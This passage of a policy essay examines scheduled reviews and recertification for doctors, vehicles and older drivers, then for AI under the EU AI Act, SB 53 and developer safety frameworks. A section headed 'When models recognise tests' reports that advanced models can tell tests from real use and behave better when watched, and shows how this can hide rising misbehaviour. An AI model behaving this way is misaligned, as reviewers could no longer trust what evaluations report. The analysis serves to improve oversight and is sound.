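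Safeguards become obsolete, and the NRC is right that somebody should check them. A regulator can set a date for reviewing a safeguard and leave it in force until there is a published analysis and a decision. But the review may never happen, because missing the date has no consequence. Legislators could create one by making a permission expire instead of the safeguard. For example, if operators wanted more freedom to modify their plants, that freedom could expire unless the regulator had finished reviewing the safeguards that depended on it.

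Expiry also becomes less credible as more people rely on a permission. Under a long-standing NRC rule, a reactor can keep running after its licence expires if the operator applied for renewal at least five years beforehand and the agency has not yet decided. This is fair to the operator, who shouldn't have to close a plant because officials are slow, but it means the reactor keeps running when the review is late. Congress extended Section 702 twice in 2026 for a similar reason. Texas, by contrast, could let its lottery commission expire because another department could run the lottery.

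## Recertification and what it measurably changes

Recertification requires a doctor, driver or car owner to pass a check before their certificate expires. The check may be an examination, an interview or a half-hour inspection of the car at a garage. People who fail can usually fix the problem and try again, but those who never attend lose the certificate. This depends on the government being willing to let certificates lapse, which it can do more easily with one doctor's certificate than with a power station's licence, because the doctor's patients can see somebody else.

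A recertification rule can have three effects. The check may find people whose skills have declined, the approaching date may prompt everyone to study or make repairs, and some people may give up the certificate to avoid the check. Suppose 1,000 crane operators hold certificates, of whom 950 make two serious errors each a year and the other 50, whose skills have declined, make six each.

| What the renewal rule does | Operators remaining | Errors per operator |
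|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2.20 |
| Finds half of those who have declined, and retraining restores their skills | 1,000 | 2.10 |
| Prompts everyone to study, which cuts all errors by 5 per cent | 1,000 | 2.09 |
| Causes 100 operators to leave, good and bad in proportion | 900 | 2.20 |
| Causes 100 operators to leave, including half of those who have declined | 900 | 2.11 |

Three of these outcomes produce nearly the same average, but studying harder doesn't specifically address decline. A study that measures average quality therefore can't show whether the rule caught drift. More useful measures are how many people's decline went unnoticed until the check, or whether the risk of an accident grows with the time since the last check.

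Researchers can measure the effects of recertification better than those of nuclear reviews. Even the United States has fewer than 100 operating reactors, all under the same federal rules, but a country may have thousands of doctors and millions of cars. Lawmakers often exempt people who already hold a certificate, which creates a comparison group. Researchers can also compare neighbouring states, which adopt and repeal their rules at different times.

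### Doctors with and without an expiry date

When the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) stopped issuing lifetime certificates in 1990, internists who already had one kept it. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement and ambulatory care-sensitive hospitalizations* (Gray et al., 2014) compared 956 internists who first qualified for a certificate in 1991, and had to renew it in 2001, with 974 who had received theirs in 1989 and were exempt. The study followed about 154,000 of these doctors' Medicare patients from 1999 to 2005, excluding the renewal year. The main outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented.

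| Yearly figure | Had to renew: before and after | Exempt: before and after | Adjusted difference in growth (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients | 37.9 to 61.8 | 37.0 to 61.4 | 0.1 (−1.7 to 1.9) |
| Cost per patient | $5,157 to $7,633 | $5,133 to $7,793 | −$167 (−$270.50 to −$63.50) |

Requiring doctors to renew their certification made no detectable difference to admissions. Costs grew less among patients whose doctors had to renew, by about 2.5 per cent of the average cost. The doctors may have ordered fewer useless tests or provided less care, and the admissions figures don't show which.

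The comparison is strong because the doctors' certification year, not their own choice, decided which group they were in. The confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 1.7 admissions per 1,000, or about 3 per cent, so a large average benefit is unlikely. But the comparison could easily miss drift in a few doctors. If 2 per cent of internists had declined so far that their patients had 20 per cent more preventable admissions, finding and retraining every one would reduce the average by only 0.4 per cent. The doctors were also only ten to twelve years past their first certificate in 2001, so few would have declined much.

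In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014) compared 71 internists whose certificates expired with 34 whose certificates did not. All were later in their careers and worked at four medical centres for US veterans. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten measures, which included screening for bowel cancer, control of blood pressure and diabetes, and the use of recommended heart drugs.

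That result is reassuring about the doctors with lifetime certificates, but the study was small. For aspirin after a heart attack, for example, the odds of correct treatment could have been as much as 42 per cent lower or 68 per cent higher in one group than in the other. Hayes and colleagues also adjusted for the years since certification. The doctors with lifetime certificates had nearly all been certified for longer, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rule from that of time.

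Studies of doctors who chose whether to renew have been more favourable. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status and Performance* followed 1,260 internists who first received certificates in 1991 and compared those who still held one 20 years later with those who did not. Hui and Shroff (2018) report in *ABIM research suggests that doctors who maintain board certification provide better patient care* that the doctors who had kept their certificates did better on standard measures of recommended care. But conscientious doctors may be more likely both to renew and to follow recommendations, so the certificate may have made no difference to how they worked.

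Findings in the wider literature are mixed. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked recertification with better results, 14 found no link and three found worse results. It describes the studies as too weak to support firm conclusions.

### Whether British appraisals find struggling doctors

Britain introduced a different system, called revalidation, in December 2012. Doctors collect evidence about their work, including complaints and feedback from patients and colleagues, and discuss it at an annual appraisal. They do not sit a standard test. Usually every five years, a senior doctor known as a responsible officer recommends whether the General Medical Council, the national regulator, should renew each doctor's licence.

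In *Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England*, Archer, Bloor and colleagues (2018) tested for three effects similar to those in the crane example. They expected revalidation to improve the worst doctors, improve the whole profession somewhat, and cause some doctors to leave. They used hospital records from 2008 to 2015 to examine deaths, readmissions and similar measures for six conditions and operations, such as heart attacks, strokes and hip replacements. Revalidation had no measurable effect on the care given by consultants (senior hospital doctors), either overall or among those who had performed poorly before 2012.

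These measures were not very sensitive. With one exception, differences between doctors and between hospitals explained no more than 11 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and most consultants treated too few patients for a reliable individual score. Archer and colleagues therefore also studied about 100 closed cases in which someone had raised a concern about a general practitioner.

This is more direct evidence about drift, and it is discouraging. Most concerns came from patients' complaints. Appraisals rarely led to one, except when a doctor had failed to take part in the process. Some interviewees did not want appraisers to look for problems, because they valued the meeting as a confidential "safe space". When officials investigated a complaint, they quite often found other faults that nobody had reported and that the annual appraisal had usually missed. About half of the closed cases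 ended with advice to discuss the matter at the next appraisal, but nobody had a way to check that this happened.

The responsible officers had a better opinion of revalidation. They gave many examples of improvements, especially in dealing with doctors who were already causing concern. Hospitals also built systems to send complaints and records of serious incidents to the appraiser, so the doctor no longer had to supply them. Those systems may help later reviewers even if the first round of appraisals found little.

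The clearest measured effect was on how many doctors left practice. *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* (Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues, 2019) followed 19,334 consultants in English hospitals. After revalidation began, consultants still waiting for their first recommendation stopped practising at 2.33 times the earlier rate. But those who had already received a positive recommendation also left at 1.85 times the earlier rate, possibly because of changes to pension rules and the reorganisation of the health service. If the second figure reflects only outside changes like these, revalidation raised the rate of departure by about a quarter (2.33 ÷ 1.85 = 1.26). Even this estimate may be too high, because consultants who already planned to retire had little reason to complete revalidation first.

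The departures do not seem to have removed the worst doctors. Gutacker and colleagues compared death rates within 30 days of admission for patients of consultants who left and patients of those who stayed. After revalidation began, the gap in planned surgery widened slightly, with leavers doing worse, but the change was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Death rates are a crude measure of a doctor's work, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference in quality. On this evidence, the health service lost some consultants early without a measurable gain in quality.

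### Cars with fewer defects and as many accidents

A car's brakes and tyres wear gradually, and an inspector can measure the wear, so periodic inspection should be good at catching drift. *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities*, a US analysis from 2023, reviews two large Norwegian studies of whether inspection also prevents accidents. In one, Fosser ran a randomised experiment, which is rare in this field, with about 204,000 cars. Inspectors examined 46,000 cars every year for three years and another 46,000 once, and left 112,000 to the ordinary roadside checks. Accident rates did not differ between the groups, although the inspected cars were in better condition.

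Christensen and Elvik returned to the question in 2007, after Norway had introduced regular inspections for all cars. *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (2023) reports their findings that cars with more defects had more accidents, and that inspections greatly reduced the number of defects but had no effect on accidents. Christensen and Elvik suggested that people may drive more cautiously when they know their car is in poor condition, and less so after a repair. Owners who neglect their cars may also be careless drivers, in which case repairs would not make them safer.

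The Norwegian inspections succeeded by the test used for nuclear plants and dams, because they found gradual deterioration that the owners had left alone, but they did not reduce accidents. Reviewers can catch drift in something that matters less than everyone assumed, and the only way to find that out is to measure harm separately.

New Jersey offers a test in the opposite direction. In 2010 it stopped vehicle safety inspections, but kept emissions checks, to save about $12 million a year. Vehicle malfunctions accounted for roughly 2 per cent of accidents both before and after the change, according to Insurance Journal (2014). *It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) compared New Jersey's deaths in crashes involving car failure with those in a "synthetic" New Jersey, a mix of states that had kept inspections, weighted to match New Jersey's record before 2010 as closely as possible.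 For yearly deaths from car failure, the mix was mostly Massachusetts, Virginia and Rhode Island.

Deaths from car failure did not rise significantly relative to this mix. Hoagland and Woolley also checked whether the gap grew over the next five years, as it should have if uninspected cars were slowly getting worse, and found no sign that it did. This is better evidence about drift than a single before-and-after comparison. But deaths from car failure are rare, so a small increase could be hidden by normal variation.

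The 2023 analysis itself reached the opposite conclusion. It used records of fatal accidents in all 50 states from 1980 to 2015 and found 5.5 per cent fewer deaths per registered vehicle in states with inspections (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 10.6 per cent). The 5.5 per cent estimate looks too high. If malfunctions are involved in 2 per cent of crashes, and such crashes are three times as likely to be fatal, as figures from Texas suggest, they account for about 6 per cent of fatal crashes. Inspections would have to prevent nearly all of these to reduce deaths by 5.5 per cent. Malfunctions would account for a larger share if police often overlook worn tyres and brakes, but an effect near the bottom of the range seems more plausible.

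A 1986 New Zealand study by White fits the idea of drift best. It found that a car's chance of an accident rose with the time since its last inspection, whatever the car's age. Newer results may differ because cars have become more reliable and deteriorate less between inspections. Hoagland and Woolley cite work by Keeler suggesting that American inspections saved lives into the late 1970s but not afterwards. Inspections may still be worthwhile for vehicles that wear faster or do more damage. Elvik (2022) found that in Norway, more inspections of heavy vehicles were associated with fewer accidents.

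### Older drivers who stop driving

Many American states require older drivers to renew their licences more often, to appear in person or to take a test. David Grabowski and colleagues compared these rules in 2004. HealthDay's *In-Person License Renewals Cut Elderly Driver Deaths* (2004) reports that drivers over 85 had a 17 per cent lower risk of death on the road in states that required in-person renewal. Vision tests, road tests and more frequent renewals made little difference by themselves.

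A visit to a licence office may do more than a driving test because the staff can notice that somebody is confused or can barely walk. In Missouri, licence office staff made 27 per cent of the referrals for medical review in one group of drivers, most often for reasons like these. The University of Iowa found that drivers referred by licensing officials were more likely to have their licences restricted, while those referred by police or doctors were more likely to lose their licences. Licensing staff may therefore be noticing decline earlier than police or doctors do.

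The visit may also discourage people from renewing. In 2004 Florida began requiring a vision test for drivers aged 80 and over who renewed by post or online. A fifth of those eligible did not apply. Of those who did, 93 per cent succeeded, so fewer than six in every 100 eligible drivers applied and failed. Fatal crashes in this age group fell by 17 per cent, with no such fall in two neighbouring states. Nobody knows how many of those who did not apply were unsafe, how many had already stopped driving and how many disliked the paperwork.

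Newer evidence is less clear. *Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement and injury rates* (Hamann, Davis and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 states from 2000 to 2019. Seven relaxed their rules on renewal periods or in-person visits, and the other six left theirs unchanged. Where in-person renewal was least frequent, crash rates were 8 per cent higher among drivers aged 65 to 74. They were also 15 per cent higher among drivers aged 40 to 54, although that difference was not statistically significant. Few people aged 40 to 54 have declined enough for a clerk to notice, so other differences between the states probably explain part of both figures.

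Hamann and colleagues also found that injury rates among drivers aged 75 and over were 18 per cent higher five years after states relaxed their rules, with a confidence interval from no change to a 39 per cent increase. They calculated the rates per head of population, so the rates fall when old people give up driving, even if those who still drive are no safer.

Japan has required drivers aged 75 and over to take a cognitive test at licence renewal since 2009, and since 2017 those with poor results have needed a doctor to rule out dementia. The University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety* describes a fall in crashes among men after the 2017 change, but also more injuries to older pedestrians and cyclists. The Hospitalist gives the estimates as 3,670 fewer collisions and 959 more injuries, which can't be subtracted from each other because many collisions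 injure nobody. The researchers think the main cause was that men surrendered their licences voluntarily or drove less, which would mean the change worked mostly by reducing how much older men drove.

Siren and Haustein reviewed the research, compared licensing rules across the European Union, and found no evidence that the benefits of screening drivers by age outweigh the disadvantages. They argue that it restricts older people's mobility and may make them less safe. A more selective rule would reduce that harm. Japan has moved partly in this direction by adding tests triggered by traffic violations to its scheduled checks. *Association Between Older Drivers' Signs and Motor Vehicle Crashes in Japan* explains that a driver of 75 or over who ignores a traffic signal or drives the wrong way must take the cognitive test immediately, and a road test at the next renewal.

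### Burden, relevance and the move to continuous assessment

British and American doctors object that recertification takes too much time for too little benefit. Gutacker and colleagues found that British doctors reported spending an average of 26.4 hours on their latest appraisal, which would come to 132 hours over a five-year cycle. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* puts the average ten-year cost of the American programme at $23,607 for a general internist, much of it the value of the doctor's time. Archer and colleagues concluded that they could not show revalidation to be cost-effective.

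Supporters of the American programme could cite the savings in the 2014 comparison. The doctors who had to renew each had about 88 of the studied patients, so a saving of $167 per patient comes to about $14,700 a year per doctor, which would repay the cost within two years. That calculation assumes the saving is real and does not harm patients. It also compares a saving from the original programme with the cost of a later, more demanding one.

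The second objection is that the examination tests the wrong things. Critics complained of cramming trivia that had little to do with their patients, and many hospitals required doctors to hold a current certificate to work there. The board can reply that higher scores are associated with better patient outcomes. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths and Hospital Readmissions* (2024) describes a study that found this association among nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors. The study supports testing doctors at the start of their careers, but it does not establish that scores fall as doctors age or that retesting reverses the decline. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, accepted that most internists' knowledge will erode unless they keep learning, but found little support for the assumption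 that recertified doctors have better patient outcomes.

The board first tried to make its programme more continuous in 2014, when it required an assessment every two years as well as the ten-yearly examination. Gilman, Miller and Goldstein (2017) write in *Board Certification* that internists went into "open revolt". Nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition against the changes. Since 2022, internists have been able to replace the long examination with 30 questions every quarter for five years. They may look things up, and they see the correct answers as they go.

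This arrangement should be better at prompting doctors to learn, because they find out about a gap in their knowledge within minutes instead of cramming once a decade. It can also reveal a sudden decline sooner, but it is less good at revealing a slow one. A doctor who knows the answers to 75 per cent of such questions will typically score about 8 percentage points above or below that in any quarter by chance. Even scores for two full years, with 120 questions each, will typically differ by 5 or 6 points by chance. If the doctor's knowledge slipped by one point a year, the four-point drop between the first year and the fifth would be hard to distinguish from luck.

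The board could address some of this by adding up several years of answers and comparing the total with a fixed standard instead of the doctor's previous score. The questions would still test only knowledge. A doctor who answers them all correctly may have stopped listening to patients or become careless about following up test results. To detect that, a reviewer would have to look at a sample of the doctor's cases.

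## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews in AI rules

Laws and company policies on AI contain scheduled reviews. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act puts an expiry date on some approvals, while most other rules require a yearly review by a developer or a public body.

| Rule and interval | Subject | Reviewer | Standard | If nobody does the review, or it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU certificates, up to 4 or 5 years | One AI system | Independent testing body | Legal requirements for high-risk systems | The certificate expires, or the testing body restricts, suspends or withdraws it |
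| EU annual review | Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | European Commission | Serious harms that the lists don't cover | The lists stay the same until somebody amends them |
| EU code of practice, 12 months | A developer's safety framework | The developer | Current best methods and the developer's own risk limits | Models stay available unless the developer or the Commission acts |
| California's SB 53, yearly, and New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A developer's safety framework | The developer | Mainly the developer's own judgement | Models stay available, but the state can seek fines for some breaches |

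### Certificates that expire

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include safety-related parts of products listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing. Certain high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a government has authorised.

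The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can ask for an extension, but the notified body must first reassess the system under the normal procedures. If the provider doesn't ask, the certificate lapses, which is safer than having a protection lapse. The notified body can also act before the certificate expires if the system stops meeting the requirements, although it must consider whether the provider can correct the problem in time.

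Few systems will have such a certificate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, lists the systems that notified bodies may assess. The only Annex III systems on the list are biometric, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition. Developers of software for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams assess their own systems, so they have no certificate that could expire.

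The amendment also postponed the requirements that the certificates cover to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Certificates issued on those dates could last until December 2031 and August 2033 respectively.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption does not account for drift in how people use an unchanged system. A company could start by using software to rank applicants for a few jobs and later use it for every job, without a design change that would bring the software under the rules.

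Four years is also a long time in AI. In July 2025, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the European market. By December 2026, their developers had replaced all three, and leading companies were releasing new versions every few months. At one version every four months, a company would release 12 during the term of a four-year certificate.

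That comparison is not quite fair, because a certificate covers a particular system, whose provider may keep the same model for years. The act requires a new assessment if the provider makes a "substantial modification", but it exempts changes that the provider planned and the notified body assessed at the outset. Four years may be reasonable for software that stays the same in a stable setting, but it is far longer than the earlier interval formulas would suggest for a system that changes every month. Whether such a system is reassessed sooner depends largely on how strictly notified bodies interpret "substantial" and whether they consider small modifications together.

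### The Commission's reviews of the law

Article 112 also requires the Commission to review the act itself. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July amendment left the dates of these reviews unchanged. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, so the Commission will have less experience with them to draw on.

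| Review and deadline | Months of experience with Annex III rules, original timetable | Months under the new timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered by Annex III, and supervision: August 2028 | 24 | 8 |
| The whole act: August 2029 | 36 | 20 |
| Enforcement: August 2031 | 60 | 44 |

The first of these reviews is due on the day the rules for Annex I systems begin to apply. That review and the review of the whole act will each be repeated every four years, so a weakness that takes two or three years to appear might not come under scheduled review until 2032 or 2033.

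The Commission must also consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices and the uses listed in Annex III. It completed the first annual review in May 2026, nearly 22 months after the act entered into force. The newest incident data in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) are from May 2025. The act sets no penalty for a late review, and the existing lists remained in force.

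For the review, officials consulted member states and the public and sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents. They examined about 30 per cent of these more closely and identified one clear gap. The act did not ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Most member states that responded thought it was too early to change the lists. This was fair, since enforcement of the bans had not begun and the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

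Seven weeks later, the Parliament and Council adopted a ban on such systems, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The review deserves little credit for discovering the problem, because the incidents came mostly from press reports and legislators were already negotiating the amendment. A database of news stories is also a poor tool for finding drift, because it records events such as a wrongful arrest or a faked video but misses an office that checks slightly fewer of its software's decisions each year.

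The annual reviews continue for as long as the Commission has the power to amend the act's details, including Annex III, without new legislation. The Parliament and Council granted that power for five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it renews automatically for another five years unless either institution objects at least three months before it ends, so the annual reviews also continue by default.

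### Annual reviews by developers

The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its strictest chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. Each developer of these models writes a safety framework that describes how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept, and what precautions it will take.

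The developer must reassess this framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. Such reasons could include a serious incident, a weakened safeguard or a change in a model's abilities. The reassessment covers whether the developer has followed the framework and whether the framework suits the models, both as they are now and as the developer expects to build and use them over the next year.

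The code also requires a report on each model before release. For a developer's most capable models, it asks for an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a better model is due within a month. The developer may reuse parts of earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate", so these updates could carry over old mistakes, as happened at Oroville.

The main weakness is that developers review themselves. They must give their unredacted frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code, a developer must not proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. But a model's permission to be on the market does not lapse if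 its developer misses an annual review.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If a developer changes its framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a developer commits breaches such as failing to publish a required document or follow its framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires an annual review from the start of 2027.

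The companies' frameworks have mostly tied detailed assessments to a model's development or release. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before deployment. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Anthropic moved closer to a fixed calendar in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced risk reports every three to six months. Each company writes its own standard and can revise it, so a framework could become more lenient over several annual reviews while the company complied with every version. A reviewer would have to compare the latest version with the first to detect the change.

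Legal definitions can drift too. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that the strictest rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. A fixed threshold can also miss a powerful model if developers learn to train it with less computing. The EU's annual review does not cover this threshold. California's law is better on this point because it requires a state department to reconsider the definitions every year from 2027.

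The drafters wanted the code itself reviewed regularly, for example every two years. The amended act requires the Commission to evaluate codes of practice "regularly" but sets no interval.

### Proposals for layered timing

An annual review would miss much of what happens to a model whose settings change weekly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine some parts of a company more often than others.

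| Part of the company | Timing of the check |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture and security | A deep review every six or twelve months |
| Training runs, releases and incidents | A review whenever one occurs |
| Model behaviour, settings and patterns of use | Continuous automated monitoring |

Each certificate would name the conditions it depended on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete. Such a certificate could lose force within days, whereas an EU certificate remains valid until it expires or a notified body intervenes.

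It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system's behaviour may change subtly or gradually, and that experts have not agreed how large a change should require recertification. A company could make many changes that were each too small to count, like the hospital's purchases of equipment. Under the proposal, a lead auditor combines the evidence from all three layers, much as a team does in a nuclear global assessment. That auditor would be well placed to add up the small changes, but would need a record of the system as it was when first certified.

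*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) puts expiry dates on evidence. Each test result records which components it depends on and how heavily. A major update to a critical component invalidates the result, while a minor update calls for a new test. A patch to a moderately important component has no effect. An organisation's authorisation to use the system ends after 90 to 365 days, depending on the possible harm, and cannot outlast the evidence behind it.

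Under these rules, 20 patches to a moderately important component would not trigger any new tests. Srivastava acknowledges that the method does not model how changes accumulate and suggests that organisations set their own limit on total change. The expiry date is a useful backstop, but the intervals are only examples, and nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

### The argument from aviation

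Aviation regulators must also decide when to require fresh approval of the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. Engineers have to show that such a tool is fit for purpose, because one that gives wrong answers could hide a fault in the aircraft. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the approval carries over to a new project if the tool and its surroundings are identical. If only the surroundings have changed, it carries over only if the applicant shows that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must first analyse the effects and requalify whatever they touch.

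Zietsman wants the same default for documents that govern AI, such as a company policy or the standing instructions given to a model. Each document should list the events that end its validity, set a date after which somebody must revalidate it even if none of those events has happened, and name the person responsible for starting the revalidation. Most such documents now remain in force indefinitely unless somebody questions them.

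For example, a hospital's policy on software that reads scans could expire after one year, or sooner if the supplier changed the model or the number of scans per radiologist rose by a fifth. The last condition would catch a change in the hospital's workload, which no test of the software could reveal.

The analogy has limits, which Zietsman partly accepts. Aviation engineers can trace conventional software back to written requirements, but nobody can do this for the behaviour of a trained model. A hospital could therefore write a sensible condition, such as "valid while the software's error rate stays the same", and have no reliable way to tell when the software stopped meeting it. A fixed date matters more in that case.

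Zietsman also claims, too strongly, that no current AI rule requires such a statement of validity, and promotes the author's own commercial-style checklist as the remedy. The EU code already requires a developer's report to give the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for a model's safety would no longer hold. This meets the first part of what Zietsman wants, but the code does not make the approval lapse when one of those conditions occurs.

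### When models recognise tests

Most of these reviews rely partly on testing models, and since 2025 developers and outside researchers have reported that advanced models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Some models' written reasoning has included comments that a scenario looked artificial. In some experiments, models behaved better when they appeared to recognise a test. This makes good results harder to interpret, although the evidence does not show that models always behave this way or that every good result is misleading.

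Hospital staff may also behave differently during an inspection, but surprise reviews are less useful for a model because, if it can recognise the questions, it can behave differently whenever the review takes place. Testing more often with similar questions would not help either.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and otherwise behaves as it does in real use. If it comes to recognise more tests, it could appear to be improving while it is getting worse.

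| | Misbehaviour in real use | Tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour seen in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annual review | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Second annual review | 3% | 90% | 0.3% |

Real misbehaviour has tripled, but the reviewers measure a fall of two-fifths. Larger samples would not correct this error. Srivastava calculates that 60 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 6 per cent, and that limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in trials as in use.

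Reviewers can reduce the problem by relying less on staged tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest simulating realistic traffic and, for the most demanding audits, taking random samples from a company's logs. The EU code provides for outside evaluators to see a model's written reasoning, where available, and test versions with fewer safeguards. Records of real use are probably the best check on slow change, because reviewers can compare this year's with last year's. But reviewers have to protect users' privacy, and some failures are too rare to appear in a sample.

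### Dependence in the organisations that use AI

Nearly all of these rules provide for checks on an AI system, its developer or the law itself, but dependence builds up in the hospitals, banks and public offices that use AI. Suppose a hospital buys certified scan-reading software in 2028, and its radiologists still read every scan. Over the next five years the hospital leaves vacancies unfilled and lets the software handle more scans alone. In 2033 the notified body finds that the software meets every requirement and renews the certificate. The renewal may be right, but nobody has had to check whether the hospital could still diagnose its patients without the software.

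Such dependence also weakens the certificate as a safeguard. A notified body must act proportionately when it suspends or withdraws a certificate. If dozens of hospitals could not function without the software, the body would have a strong reason to impose a mild restriction instead, even for a serious fault.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certificates with expiry dates for a particular system, purpose and place, such as one hospital's use of a diagnostic tool. A regulator would score five aspects of the deployment, including risk and human control, and approve it only if every score reached a minimum. As written, the formula needs correcting because a higher risk score would make approval easier. Even a corrected version would establish whether the tool was safe to use in the hospital, but not whether the hospital could manage without it.

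The AI Act requires public bodies and certain companies to assess the effects on people's rights before they first use many high-risk systems. They must update the assessment if they consider that the relevant facts have changed, so this trigger depends on an organisation noticing its own drift.

In the European Commission's first annual review, several respondents wanted Annex III to cover AI that infrastructure depends on to keep running, as well as AI that performs a safety function. The Commission decided to monitor the matter further. Adding such systems to Annex III would subject them to more safety requirements, but a water company could meet all of these and still be unable to supply water if its AI failed. Reviewers would have to examine the company itself to find out whether it could.

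## Reassessing an institution that depends on AI

An institution depends on AI if it could no longer do its work to an acceptable standard without its AI systems. It can reach that point without breaking a rule or suffering a breakdown, and its AI may pass every test along the way.

### Losing influence without a failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need human participation. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because governments need them to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies, and an official or soldier can refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, people would keep their votes but lose the influence that comes from being needed. The paper compares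 this with states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their taxpayers and respond to them less.

This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or seeking power. Each could do what its owner wanted, and public services might even improve. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but can no longer change how their society is run. In the extreme one, they struggle to meet basic needs, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

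Each step towards dependence on AI can be sensible. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because one model usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Automating a chart doesn't need a safety review, but hundreds of such decisions can leave an organisation with few people who know how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of skill to start early, because firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take it over.

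A weak point in the argument is the link between doing work and having influence. A minister who uses AI to check draft laws might understand more of them and gain control. Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work out how to tell helpful assistance from displacement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The prediction about civilisation needs that assumption, but a single office can become dependent on existing AI, and reviewers could measure that dependence.

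### Whether people lose skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced such software. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis.

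That is a fall of about a fifth, which would matter to patients if AI caused it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference. It also covered only one country and a short period. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software wasn't prompting them. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further research.

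A longer Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
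|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

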